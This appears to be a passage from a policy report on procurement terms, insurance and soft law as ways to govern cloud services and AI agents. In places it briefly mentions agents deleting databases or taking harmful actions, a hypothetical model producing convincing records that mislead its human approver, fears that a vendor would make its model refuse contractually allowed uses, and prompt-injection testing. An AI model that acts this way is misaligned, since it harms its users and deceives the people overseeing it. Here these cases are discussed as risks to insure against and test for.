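The US government was one of the few cloud customers large enough to refuse a provider's standard terms. In December 2010 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal spending, told agencies to move their computing to the cloud where feasible. A year later it set up the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) to give agencies a common way to approve cloud services. Providers were supposed to go through the program if they wanted to sell to federal agencies, but could otherwise ignore it.

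Purchasing terms can spread beyond the buyer that wrote them. A seller that has built access logs for its largest customer may find it cheaper to offer them to everyone, and smaller buyers can copy the large buyer's requirements. FedRAMP's requirements spread partly in this way. The Defense Department told contractors that store sensitive defense information in an outside cloud to use one that meets FedRAMP's moderate requirements or their equivalent. In 2021, a non-profit group launched StateRAMP, a similar scheme for state and local governments. But large providers also built separate versions for government customers, such as Amazon's GovCloud and Microsoft's GCC High, so a hospital that buys the ordinary version does not necessarily get the same protection.

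### How a service gets approved

FedRAMP selects its requirements from a catalogue of security controls that NIST had already published for federal systems in 2005. The provider first determines whether its service's impact level is low, moderate or high, based on how badly a security failure could harm an agency's work, its assets or individuals. Each level has a baseline, the minimum set of controls. Under the catalogue's fifth revision, the low, moderate and high baselines contain 156, 323 and 410 controls.

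The provider then documents how it meets each control, and an accredited outside firm tests whether it does. The provider usually hires and pays this firm, as it would for a SOC 2 report, but cannot write its own list of controls.

Next, the provider needs a federal agency that wants the service. An official there reviews the results and signs an "authority to operate", which accepts the remaining risk on the agency's behalf. The FedRAMP office reviews the package and lists the service on a public marketplace. The office is part of the General Services Administration (GSA), which does much of the government's buying. Until 2024 some providers could apply to a board of chief information officers from GSA and the Departments of Defense and Homeland Security instead of finding an agency.

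A second agency can then rely on the same package and sign its own authority to operate without repeating the tests. GSA calls this "do once, use many times", and it is the main economic argument for the program. After approval, the provider must still report monthly vulnerability scans and have an outside assessor repeat some of the tests every year.

### Use, cost and speed

GAO's *Cloud Computing Security* (2019) found that 24 large agencies increased their cloud service authorizations from 390 in June 2017 to 926 in July 2019. Each agency's approval is counted separately, so one service used by ten agencies counts as ten. According to GAO's *Cloud Security* (2024), the number then rose by about 60 percent by April 2023, which would make it nearly 1,500.

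OMB required agencies to use the program, but they did not always do so. In the 2019 survey, 15 of the 24 agencies reported using cloud services outside the program, and one used 90 such services. Nine reported unapproved services in the later study. GAO also found that OMB was not monitoring compliance and recommended that it do so, but by January 2024 OMB had not adequately acted on the recommendation. Sellers have less reason to meet the program's requirements if agencies will buy from them anyway.

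Nobody knows what an authorization typically costs. The six agencies and 13 providers that GAO questioned in 2023 gave estimates from tens of thousands to millions of dollars, partly because OMB had never told them which costs to count and they counted different ones. Costs at the upper end are a serious barrier. A firm with a 10 percent profit margin would need $10 million in federal sales to recover the cost of a $1 million authorization.

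Small firms also struggled to find an agency to sponsor them. An agency has little reason to spend staff time on a product it has never used, and a new supplier cannot easily show its product's value before it is allowed to sell to the government. Established suppliers already have customers who can sponsor their next product. Providers told GAO that sponsors were hard to find and that assessors were inconsistent. Agencies said that providers arrived unprepared and that they themselves had too little money and staff to sponsor anyone. Both sides complained about slow replies.

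GAO's Dave Hinchman told Federal News Network that agencies' reuse of one another's approvals was also not working as well as people wanted, and that GAO had not found the root cause. Part of the reason may be that each official who signs an approval remains responsible for their own agency's risk.

FedRAMP's slow reviews were not always strict. ProPublica reported that the program authorized Microsoft's GCC High even though reviewers lacked confidence in their ability to assess its security. Microsoft had failed for years to supply the encryption documents and evidence they wanted. The approval included a kind of "buyer beware" notice to agencies, according to a passage from the investigation quoted in *On Microsoft's Lousy Cloud Security* (Schneier, 2026). Tony Sager, a former National Security Agency computer scientist, told ProPublica that this was "security theater".

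In FedRAMP's defense, the notice disclosed the doubts, and each agency could still decide for itself. But agencies can reuse the first review only if they can trust it, and an approval with a warning leaves them to do the work themselves. The approval also shows how hard it is to refuse a supplier the government can hardly do without.

An authorized service can be breached even when reviewers had no such doubts. In 2023, hackers whom the US government linked to China read the email of senior State and Commerce Department officials, which Microsoft hosted on an authorized service. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel, blamed avoidable errors at Microsoft and recommended that FedRAMP re-examine older authorizations. GAO's two reports measured use, cost and procedure, so they do not show whether authorized services suffer fewer breaches than others.

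One advantage of purchasing terms over voluntary schemes is that lying about compliance carries a greater legal risk. The False Claims Act, a Civil War law against defrauding the government, allows triple damages, and since 2021 the Justice Department has had an initiative to use it against contractors that misrepresent their cybersecurity. A firm that wrongly calls itself "SOC 2 certified" on its website faces a much smaller risk.

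### The 2022 act and the redesign

For eleven years FedRAMP rested on an OMB policy memorandum. In December 2022 Congress put it into law through the FedRAMP Authorization Act, which replaced the old board and set up an advisory committee with members from government and industry. The act also tells agencies to presume that an existing security assessment is adequate, in an attempt to get them to reuse assessments. It was to expire after five years, so Congress would have to revisit the program.

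The transition went badly at first. OMB issued new rules in July 2024, and the administration closed the board's approval route before its replacement was ready. The House Oversight Committee (2024) complained that this had caused a bottleneck and stranded providers who had already invested in the old route.

In March 2025 FedRAMP announced a redesign called 20x. Providers supply machine-readable evidence for a shorter list of "key security indicators" instead of the hundreds of pages they write about their controls under the older process. Software can then check much of the evidence repeatedly. For example, a provider could use its configuration data to show that every administrator account requires a second login factor. The first pilot also dropped the need for an agency sponsor.

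FedRAMP authorizations rose sharply, though mostly through the older process. GSA approved 49 services in fiscal 2024, according to Nextgov's *GSA doubles FedRAMP authorizations compared to last year* (2025), and FedRAMP counts 144 in fiscal 2025, when it also cleared its backlog. FedRAMP (2025) says it cut final review to under 30 days, but that stage begins only after the provider has prepared and an assessor has finished testing. When MeriTalk's *FedRAMP hits 500 authorized cloud services* appeared, the marketplace listed 502 services, and FedRAMP's director wanted thousands within a few years.

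The 20x numbers are much smaller. The first pilot had 26 submissions and initially approved 12, all at the low level. The second, which tested the moderate level, ran until March 2026 and received 14 qualifying submissions, according to FedRAMP (2026). The rules that followed replaced impact levels with certification classes, according to FedScoop's *FedRAMP 20x widely available to cloud services*. The FedRAMP change log records a post on 2 November 2026 celebrating the first full certification in Class C, the moderate class. It is too early to say whether the faster process catches as many problems as the slower one did. Automated checks are good at finding a missing setting but are unlikely to reveal that a supplier cannot explain its encryption.

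### Britain's G-Cloud

In February 2012 the UK government opened G-Cloud, a catalogue of cloud services whose suppliers have all signed the same framework agreement. A public body can order a service from it under a standard contract without running its own full tender. G-Cloud began with the commercial terms, whereas FedRAMP concentrates on security and leaves most commercial terms to each contract.

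Providers' standard terms usually refused responsibility for customers' data, and G-Cloud reversed this. The supplier's own terms still apply, but the government's take precedence. Under the twelfth version, from 2020, suppliers were liable for damage to property, for loss or corruption of the buyer's data, and for other failures, each up to a yearly limit written into the order. The buyer could also end the contract early on short notice, which made it easier to leave a provider whose service had got worse.

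G-Cloud was weaker on security. Government accreditors checked services at first, but from 2014 suppliers described how they met 14 security principles and buyers judged the answers. These answers were similar to the declarations that failed in the NHS app library, although a false statement under G-Cloud could breach a contract.

Small and medium-sized firms won nearly half of G-Cloud spending by value in its early years, a much larger share than they usually get of government IT spending. But most of the money went on specialist help such as consultancy rather than on hosting or software. There is also little sign that private customers gained. The changes in providers' general terms by 2019 followed consumer and data protection law, so G-Cloud's liability terms probably stayed mostly within the public sector.

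### Buying AI

In April 2025 OMB issued two memoranda, one on how agencies use AI and one on how they buy it. The buying memo, as summarized in Crowell & Moring's *OMB releases guidance to advance federal AI acquisition*, tells agencies to avoid dependence on one vendor, tie contracts to performance and make vendors identify possible biases. It also says facial recognition vendors should submit their systems to NIST's existing tests where practicable. That term is the most like FedRAMP because it relies on a test that a third party already knows how to run.

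The next memo implemented a July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which directed agencies to buy only large language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. OMB issued the memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), in December. It required contract terms on the principles in every new purchase of such a model, and it required agencies to update their buying procedures by 11 March 2026. The Department of Energy (2026) was among the agencies that issued instructions to their contracting staff.

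GSA then tried to write a single clause for AI contracts. Its March 2026 draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, barred vendors from training models on government data and required them to report security incidents within 72 hours. It also gave the government a licence for "any lawful Government purpose" and barred the system from refusing requests because of the vendor's own policies. The vendor would not have to retrain the model to comply.

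The law firm Baker Botts read this as overriding vendors' safety policies. *GSA's New AI Clause*, from the same firm, also gives the example of a 200-person company that sells a document tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The company would have to answer for its AI supplier's compliance, although it has only a click-through contract with that supplier. Cloud customers had the same problem with their suppliers in 2010, but this company would also have to meet the government's demands.

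GSA published a second draft of its AI clause in June 2026 and took comments until August. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports major objections from Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and others, including over the possible exclusion of open-source AI. The clause took effect on 19 October as a "deviation", a policy that applies until GSA withdraws it or completes formal rulemaking. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) and *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) describe the main changes.

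| Subject | March 2026 draft | Later versions | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker safeguards | Vendor tells the government within seven days | Kept | Safety |
| Testing | Government may run its own benchmarks | Kept | Safety and accuracy, but also "unsolicited ideological content" |
| Permitted use | Any lawful purpose, with no refusals under vendor policy | June draft narrowed the licence | The government's freedom of action |
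| Origin | American AI only | June draft preferred American models; issued clause eases the rules for fully open ones | Industrial policy and security of supply |
| Political content | Vendor follows the Unbiased AI Principles | Mostly gone; vendor makes "reasonable efforts" at accuracy and objectivity | The administration's policy on bias |

Some of these terms serve two purposes. A ban on foreign models can be both a reasonable security measure and a favor to domestic industry. The government's right to test for bias could catch a model that gives worse answers about some groups of people, but Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation worried that "ideological content" could mean whatever officials wanted (quoted in Will (2026), *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*). If vendors can't interpret a requirement, they can't build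 to it, and other buyers can't usefully copy it.

The AI clause requires a vendor to report any change that materially decreases "safety guardrails", but there is no agreed way to measure guardrails, so the vendor largely decides what counts as material. FedRAMP could rely on NIST's catalogue and on assessors trained to test against it, but the AI clause has no comparable catalogue or outside assessor. The government can also run its own benchmarks, and that right may prove more useful than the reporting requirement if agencies have the staff to use it.

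There is at least one sign of interest from private buyers. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026), a post on a personal blog, recommends that private contracts borrow the clause's structure: notice of a model change, access to the successor before the old model disappears, and tests run by the buyer. The March draft had set the overlap at 30 days for major versions and 15 for minor ones. One recommendation is not evidence that private buyers are copying the clause, and Zava warns them not to assume that they have GSA's bargaining power.

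### What the terms require of agents

The terms include little that is specific to AI agents. According to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), the issued clause covers an "agentic system" by name, along with chatbots and document tools, and overrides conflicting vendor terms. The reported duties are the same for all of these products. A rule on training data or model changes is as relevant to an agent as to a chatbot, but it does not address the additional risk that an agent will take a harmful action.

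The March draft came closer. If a system used "agentic processes", the vendor had to provide summaries of its intermediate steps and decision points, and the government had to have a way to intervene. The summaries would help an official work out afterwards why an agent had deleted a file or sent a payment. They would not prevent the deletion or payment, since the draft set no limits on which tools an agent could use and listed no actions that needed a person's approval.

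### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In July 2025 the AI company Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon. In a later dispute over Anthropic's Claude models, the company wanted assurances that the military would not use them for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). In February 2026 the government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* reports that all federal agencies were ordered to stop using Anthropic's technology, and discusses GSA's "any lawful" draft in the context of this dispute.

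Here the seller asked for safety conditions and the buyer refused them. The Pentagon has a reasonable argument that elected governments, rather than their suppliers, should decide how the armed forces operate within the law. But "lawful" is a weak limit on a technology for which legislators have written few specific rules. Until they write more, a supplier's conditions of use may be stricter than any statute, and a buyer that removes them may have nothing to replace them with.

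Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had used two separate legal powers to label it a supply chain risk. In August a federal judge in California ruled that one designation was unlawful retaliation (Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to block uses the contract allowed (Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defense work.

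Other parts of the government kept buying. On 27 October, Wilkinson (2026) reported in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* that GSA had negotiated a 40 percent discount on Claude for federal agencies, with no minimum purchase.

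## Do insurers set safety rules when regulators have not?

An insurer, like a large buyer, can refuse to sign a contract unless a firm meets its conditions. It also has a reason to prevent accidents, because it pays for them and keeps more of the premium when fewer happen. Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012), in *Outsourcing Regulation*, argue that private insurers sometimes regulate safety better than government does. An insurer that finds a cheap precaution can require it, lower its premiums and win customers from its rivals.

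In a condensed version of their paper, published by the Cato Institute, the two law professors describe how insurers promote safety. Insurers charge careful customers less, send engineers to inspect landfills, teach employers how to avoid injuries and investigate claims. They also pay for research, including an institute funded by American car insurers that crash-tests cars, and they developed many of the fire-safety standards that lawmakers later accepted. Owners who fit LoJack, a hidden transmitter that helps recover a stolen car, often get 20 percent off their premium. Thieves cannot tell which cars have it, so it protects the neighbours' cars too. An insurer that covers those cars has a reason to pay for this wider protection, while an individual owner has little.

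The standard objection is moral hazard, which means that people take less care when somebody else will pay for the loss. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, accepts that insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's efforts outweigh this effect. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that insures AI agents, though the company did not fund the research. Trout discusses sceptics including Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, who doubt that insurers often achieve this. Some insurers underprice risk to gain market share, or encourage customers to comply superficially and hide information.

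The sceptics' case is strongest for new technology. An insurer with no claims history does not know which precautions work. If it pays to find out, its rivals can copy what it learns. A customer who dislikes its conditions can buy elsewhere or go without cover. The insurer can also make money by charging more, without improving safety.

### Steam boilers

Steam boilers are the classic example of insurers setting safety rules where regulators had not. Congress had regulated boilers on steamboats since 1838, but hardly anyone regulated those in factories. In 1866, a year after boilers on the steamboat Sultana exploded and killed more than 1,100 people, a group in Connecticut founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company. It followed an English model and sold insurance together with regular inspections. Inspectors climbed inside the cold boiler, looked for corrosion and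 cracks, and tested the safety valve. An owner who ignored a serious defect could lose the policy.

By 1900 the company's inspectors were examining more than 200,000 boilers a year and condemning several hundred. The company also published accounts of explosions and wrote specifications for new boilers. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) did not publish its boiler code until 1915, nearly fifty years after the company opened.

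By an often-repeated count, about 1,900 boilers exploded in the United States between 1898 and 1903, killing more than 1,200 people. The company had been inspecting boilers for over thirty years by then. The count includes uninsured boilers, and industry had installed many new boilers, so it does not show whether insured boilers were safer. It does suggest that a voluntary scheme missed many dangerous boilers, probably because careless owners were the least likely to invite an inspector.

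Inspectors also could not find every defect. In 1905 a boiler explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people. Investigators blamed a hidden crack in an overlapping seam, which an ordinary inspection could easily miss. The remedy was a rule to stop manufacturers from building high-pressure boilers with such seams. Massachusetts wrote design rules within a few years, and ASME's code followed. Explosions became much rarer as states adopted the code, although better steel and better boiler designs also helped.

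Boilers suited insurers unusually well. An inspector could see most defects, a visit cost far less than an explosion, and an explosion in Ohio did not make one in Maine more likely. Public law helped too, since many states came to accept an insurer's inspection in place of their own. *The Regulatory Paradox of Climate Insurance* (2026) similarly argues that how much insurers do to reduce storm and flood losses depends heavily on the public policies that shape their market.

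### Drones

American insurers first responded to commercial drones by excluding them. Most businesses buy commercial general liability insurance, which pays when the business injures someone or damages their property. These policies already excluded injuries from aircraft that the policyholder operated, but it was unclear whether that exclusion applied to small drones. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), a private company unrelated to the international standards body, drafts the standard forms that most of these insurers use. In June 2015 it introduced optional drone exclusions. One form removed all drone cover, another removed cover for injury and damage, and a third removed cover for claims such as invasion of privacy. Other forms let an insurer restore limited cover for particular drones.

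Aviation insurers sold the missing cover separately. From 2016 a drone pilot could use Verifly, a phone app, to buy $1 million of liability cover for an hour, starting at about $10. The price varied with the location and the weather. This is close to what Ben-Shahar and Logue describe, because a pilot planning to fly in a riskier place immediately saw how much more the cover would cost.

US drone pilots could also fly without liability insurance, because neither the Section 333 exemptions nor Part 107, the 2016 rule for small drones, required it. A 2004 European Union regulation on aircraft insurance did require it of commercial operators. In the United States, the pressure to insure came from clients who wanted proof of insurance before letting a drone onto their site. Policies generally required lawful flying, so these clients also gave operators a reason to get an exemption. There seem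 to be no good figures on whether insured operators had fewer accidents, and the official accident reports were too incomplete to provide them.

### Cyber insurance

Cyber insurance, which covers losses from hacking and data breaches, has produced better evidence. In a 2019 study, Sasha Romanosky and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, examined more than 200 cyber policies that insurers had filed with regulators in New York, Pennsylvania and California, along with the application forms and pricing formulas. The forms covered the amount and type of data a firm held but included little about its technical defences. Some insurers charged nearly flat rates, while others adjusted the price for security controls. A firm with poor security could often pay much the same as a careful firm of the same size.

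Insurers became stricter when they lost money. Ransomware gangs, which lock a victim's files and demand payment, drove up claims. Claims on stand-alone American cyber policies rose from 47 percent of premiums in 2019 to about 73 percent in 2020. By late 2021 the broker Marsh was reporting that prices for its American clients had more than doubled in a year. Insurers also began to insist on particular security controls, above all multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. They also commonly asked for offline backups and software that detects intruders on individual computers.

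Firms had a strong reason to comply with insurers' requirements, but also a reason to exaggerate their compliance. In 2022 the insurer Travelers asked a federal court to cancel the policy of International Control Services, an Illinois electronics manufacturer that had suffered a ransomware attack. Travelers said the firm had claimed to use multi-factor authentication far more widely than it did, and the firm agreed to give up the policy. Ben-Shahar and Logue defend checking answers only after a claim, because it costs much less than inspecting every applicant. But the insurer then discovers a missing control too late to prevent the attack, unlike boiler inspectors, who found defects before an explosion.

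It is harder to tell whether the required controls worked. Marsh McLennan, Marsh's parent company, compared its clients' answers on security questionnaires with their claims. In its 2023 study, firms that had "hardened" their systems, for example by switching off features they did not need, were nearly six times less likely to have a cyber incident. Multi-factor authentication, the control insurers had pushed hardest, made much less difference and helped only firms that applied it to all their important accounts. Firms that harden their systems are probably more careful in other ways, so the controls may not explain the whole difference. The study still shows that insurers can learn which precautions matter.

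Insurers also learn less from cyber claims than Ben-Shahar and Logue's account suggests. Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods drew on more than sixty interviews with lawyers, investigators, insurers and others. They found that lawyers who manage the response to a breach often discourage investigators from writing detailed reports, because the victim might have to hand over those reports in a lawsuit. As a result, the insurer that pays for the investigation may not find out how the attacker got in.

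*The Dark Side of Insurance* argues that kidnappers and insurers can both profit if kidnapping continues, because kidnappers can demand more when an insurer will pay, and insurers sell more policies when kidnapping is common. The article suggests that ransomware could work the same way. Insurers did act around 2020, when claims rose faster than premiums, but they have less reason to when premiums keep up. Cyber premiums began falling again in 2023, and an insurer competing on price will find it harder to impose strict requirements.

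### Excluding AI

Until recently, most liability policies did not mention AI, so they covered many losses that it caused. Lyons (2026) writes in *Arising Out of AI?* that coverage lawyers call this "silent AI", after "silent cyber", the unstated cover for cyber losses that insurers found in their ordinary policies about twenty years ago. Insurers responded by adding exclusions and selling separate cyber cover, as they later did with drones.

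In January 2026, ISO introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI at insurers' request (Insurance Journal, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, 2026). Form CG 40 47 removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, which includes defamation. CG 40 48 removes only personal and advertising injury, and CG 35 08 applies to finished products and completed work. The choices are much like those in the 2015 drone forms.

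The form reproduced in Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025) defines generative AI broadly, as any machine-learning system trained on data that can create "content or responses", including text and code. Most AI agents run on language models, so they fall within this definition even when the harm comes from what the agent did rather than what it wrote. If an agent orders the wrong chemical for a factory and a worker is hurt, an insurer could argue that the injury arose out of generative AI. Many American courts read "arising out of" to require only a loose causal connection.

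In November 2025, Futurism's *Mind Your P's and C's* relayed a Financial Times report that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked regulators to let them exclude AI liability. Berkley's wording would apply to "any actual or alleged use" of AI. AIG told Illinois regulators that claims were likely to increase, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*, but told the Financial Times that it had no plans to use its exclusions at that point. Berkley's "absolute" exclusion applies to policies covering directors, professional errors and the management of benefit plans. It extends to a firm's own AI policies and procedures, so a firm could lose cover for a claim that its safeguards were inadequate.

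It is unclear how many policies now contain these exclusions. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who defends clients in insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal in July that insurers were filing to use the ISO forms, but that nobody would know how widely they were being used until renewals came in. She expected rapid adoption, although some insurers may prefer to cover AI for an extra premium. Joe Lam of Verisk, ISO's parent company, helped write the forms and argued that without exclusions an underwriter might refuse to insure a customer at all. His argument is reasonable for a business whose use of AI is a small part of its risk.

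A blanket exclusion is a crude safety rule because a firm that tests its agents thoroughly loses the same cover as one that does not. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management* argues that insurers should reward good practice instead. An exclusion may still make a firm more careful, since the firm bears its own losses, but only if the firm knows about it. In *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026), Erin Kenneally says that many firms have lost AI cover without realizing it. Her company sells underwriters evidence about AI risk and so benefits from the concern.

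Insurers lack good information about the risks of AI agents. Most AI lawsuits so far concern issues such as copyright, privacy and discrimination, and those claims are a poor guide to what an agent with access to a company's bank account might do. Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* (2026) reports that companies are unsure whether an autonomous system fits a cyber policy's definition of an attacker. An agent that deletes a database with a password its owner gave it is not an intruder in the usual sense.

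Insurers may not learn much about a customer's risk by asking the customer. RSA, a security company, sponsored a survey of 2,551 security and technology leaders at large organizations in autumn 2026. *The Most Confident Firms Reported The Most AI Agent Incidents* (Hinton, 2026) reports that 49 percent of those extremely confident that they could find every AI agent in their organization had had an incident involving one, compared with 17 percent of the least confident. Some firms may have become confident after an incident made them improve, and others may notice more of their incidents. In either case, an underwriter who gives a discount for confidence would be rewarding the wrong thing.

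### When one model serves a thousand customers

Underwriters also worry that many AI losses could happen at once. Lyons gives the example of a faulty vision system that passes an entire defective production run, leading to thousands of identical claims instead of one. The insurance broker Aon has warned that insurers could absorb a single $400 million loss but not thousands of losses together, according to AllMind's *AI is too risky to insure*. Losses that happen together also change which precautions a premium discount can pay for, as an invented example shows.

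Suppose that 1,000 firms use agents built on the same model, and each has a 4 percent chance a year of losing $1 million, for an expected loss of $40,000. If every loss comes from a firm's own mistakes, such as giving an agent the wrong instructions, the insurer can expect about 40 claims a year and will almost never see more than 60. Having a person approve each large payment costs a firm $12,000 a year and halves its risk, which cuts expected claims by $20,000 per firm. Ignoring its expenses and profit, the insurer can then lower the premium by $16,000, so that it and the firm are each $4,000 better off.

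Now suppose that only 1 percentage point of the risk comes from a firm's own mistakes. The other 3 points come from a fault in the model that would hit all 1,000 firms on the same day. Each firm's expected loss is still $40,000, but the insurer could owe $1 billion at once, equal to 25 years of expected claims. It needs investors to guarantee that sum. If they charge 5 percent a year, the insurer's annual costs rise by $50 million, and each firm's premium rises from $40,000 to $90,000.

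If the faulty model also produces convincing records for the human approver to check, the approver catches only the firm's own mistakes. This saves $5,000 in expected claims and barely affects the $1 billion, so no discount that reflects the reduction in risk would cover the approver's $12,000 cost. A spending limit enforced by the bank, outside the model, works much better. If it holds any loss to $100,000, the firm's expected loss falls to $4,000 and its share of the investors' charge falls to $5,000.

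| Source of losses | Precaution, at $12,000 a year | Largest discount the insurer can afford | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each firm's own mistakes | Human approver | $20,000 | Yes |
| Mostly a fault in the shared model | Human approver | $5,000 | No |
| Mostly a fault in the shared model | Spending limit outside the model | $81,000 | Yes |

The insurer needs to know which case it is in, but a year without a shared fault looks much the same in both. In such a year, the insurer would see about ten claims instead of 40 and might conclude that its customers had become more careful.

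The best precaution may be one that only the model's developer can take. Suppose the developer could halve the chance of the shared fault by spending $10 million a year on testing, which would save $15 million a year in expected claims. A single insurer covering all 1,000 firms would gain by paying for the tests. If ten insurers covered 100 firms each, each would save only $1.5 million, so none would pay alone. The developer may not pay either if its contracts limit what customers can recover, as cloud providers' contracts did.

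Car insurers solved a similar problem by funding crash tests together. For the most advanced AI, Trout proposes a legal requirement that the few leading developers insure against catastrophic losses, preferably with one specialist insurer that they own jointly. That insurer would have a reason to pay for research that helps all the developers. Trout thinks this arrangement is unlikely without a mandate. The single insurer would also have great power over the terms and would still have to price disasters that have never happened.

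### Policies for agents

Several companies now sell or plan cover for AI. S&P Global reported in February 2026 that a start-up called Testudo was preparing to underwrite AI risks. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) reports that Harbor, another start-up, raised $10 million in October to monitor a client's agents, block dangerous actions and insure the remaining risk. Harbor's monitoring is the nearest equivalent to boiler inspection, and it is continuous. AgentInsured's *AI Liability Insurance Market Map 2026* reports that Hartford Steam Boiler itself began selling AI liability cover to small businesses in March.

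Such products are likely to stay small at first. One reason, according to Molk's *Barriers to Insurance Innovation*, is that reinsurers, which insure the insurers, sign one-year contracts. They therefore have little incentive to nurture a line of business that may become large only years later.

AIUC, Trout's employer, is trying to create the missing safety rules as well as the insurance. Its co-founder Kvist told Fortune (2025) that insurance "creates financial incentives to reduce the risk", and that insurers can often require firms to take certain steps to get certified. The company's certification scheme, AIUC-1, has more than 50 controls in six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. According to CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*, an agent should have access only to the data it needs for its task, and vendors should stop one customer's data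 from leaking to another. ElevenLabs' *What is AIUC-1* also lists protection against unauthorized tool calls and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads.

A vendor seeking a certificate agrees on the scope of the audit, gathers evidence on its policies and technical controls, and submits its agent for testing. According to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, testers try to provoke false answers and unsafe actions, and the vendor fixes what they find. Certified agents then undergo new tests every quarter and a review of the controls every year. The quarterly tests improve on an annual audit because a vendor may replace the underlying model several times a year.

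AIUC developed the scheme with a group whose technical contributors come from institutions such as Stanford, MIT, MITRE, Cisco and Google Cloud, according to the Cloud Security Alliance (2026). AIUC calls AIUC-1 a standard, but no recognised standards body has approved it. The Alliance is itself a contributor, and since June certified firms have been able to display an AIUC-1 mark on its public register. Bramwell (2026) reports in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* that in October the AICPA, the accountants' institute behind SOC 2, announced a partnership with AIUC on a certification for AI systems and agents.

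Early adopters of AIUC-1 include UiPath, which sells automation software, the customer service company Intercom and the voice company ElevenLabs, according to LRQA, an assurance firm that offers related services. ElevenLabs was the first to obtain an insurance policy backed by the certification. Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* reports that the policy covers the actions of voice agents that ElevenLabs' customers deploy, and that certification involves more than 5,000 simulated attacks.

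The scheme has some of SOC 2's weaknesses. Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that AIUC-1 does not define an AI agent, so the vendor decides which agent to certify and which tools and data to include. Vendors also choose their auditors. The first accredited auditor was Schellman, whose founder defended the flexibility of SAS 70 audits in 2010. Zeltser advises buyers to check which model versions the audit covered and to ask for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

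Zeltser is most concerned that AIUC writes the requirements, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Zeltser compares this to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when the firms that issued debt paid the agencies that rated it. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money on the insurance if they issued a certificate carelessly. Hartford Steam Boiler also inspected what it insured, which was part of its strength.

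The reply depends on how much of each loss AIUC bears. A start-up that sells policies on behalf of larger insurers may earn fees on every sale while those insurers pay most of the claims. Certificates can also reach many more buyers than policies do, and AIUC pays no claim when a certified but uninsured agent causes harm. Figures comparing incidents at certified and uncertified vendors would help settle the matter, but none appear to be public yet.

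## Do official advice and voluntary codes lead to binding rules, or delay them?

An insurer's conditions bind only the firms that buy its policies, but an agency's guidance can address a whole industry, and officials can publish it without the formal procedure that a regulation needs. Trade associations can write codes for their members with even less procedure. Some legal scholars regard such texts as a sensible first stage of regulation, while others think officials feel much less need to write a rule once they have published advice.

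### The case for a warning first

An agency facing an unfamiliar product can write a rule at once, leave the product alone, or tell its makers what would lead the agency to act. In *Agency Threats*, the law professor Tim Wu (2011) defends the last option against colleagues who saw it as a symptom of a broken rulemaking process. He argues that when a technology or business model is new and the facts are unclear, a rule is likely to contain mistakes that may take years to correct. An agency can issue or withdraw a warning with little effort, and firms hear it while they can still change their products easily. Wu finds informal methods much harder to justify in a settled industry.

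Ryan Hagemann, Jennifer Huddleston Skees and Adam Thierer made a broader case for soft law in a 2018 article, and Gary Marchant reached a similar conclusion from the pacing problem. Part of their case is that legal categories go out of date. A law written for telephones fits a smartphone badly, because a smartphone is also a camera, a map and a shop. Thierer (2020), in *Soft Law in U.S. ICT Sectors*, accepts that soft law is imprecise but says it should be compared with the realistic alternative, "which in many cases may be no governance scheme whatsoever". He also rejects a strict choice between soft and hard law, since officials often start a process and leave industry and others to work out the details.

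Hagemann (2018), in *All Roads Lead to Soft Law*, traces the practice of issuing official advice to the early twentieth century, when the FDA's predecessor published "food inspection decisions" to answer questions about its rules. He lists several advantages, including that agencies can learn by trial and error and that opponents have a reason to compromise. He concedes that firms get less long-term certainty and that industry gets more chances to capture its regulator.

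Hagemann counts it as an advantage that soft law is a "political steam valve", relieving the pressure on policymakers to act before any harm has appeared. This effect is central to the dispute. It avoids a needless rule if the feared harm never comes, but it may prevent a timely one if the harm is only slow to appear. Officials cannot know at the outset which will happen.

### How advice can harden

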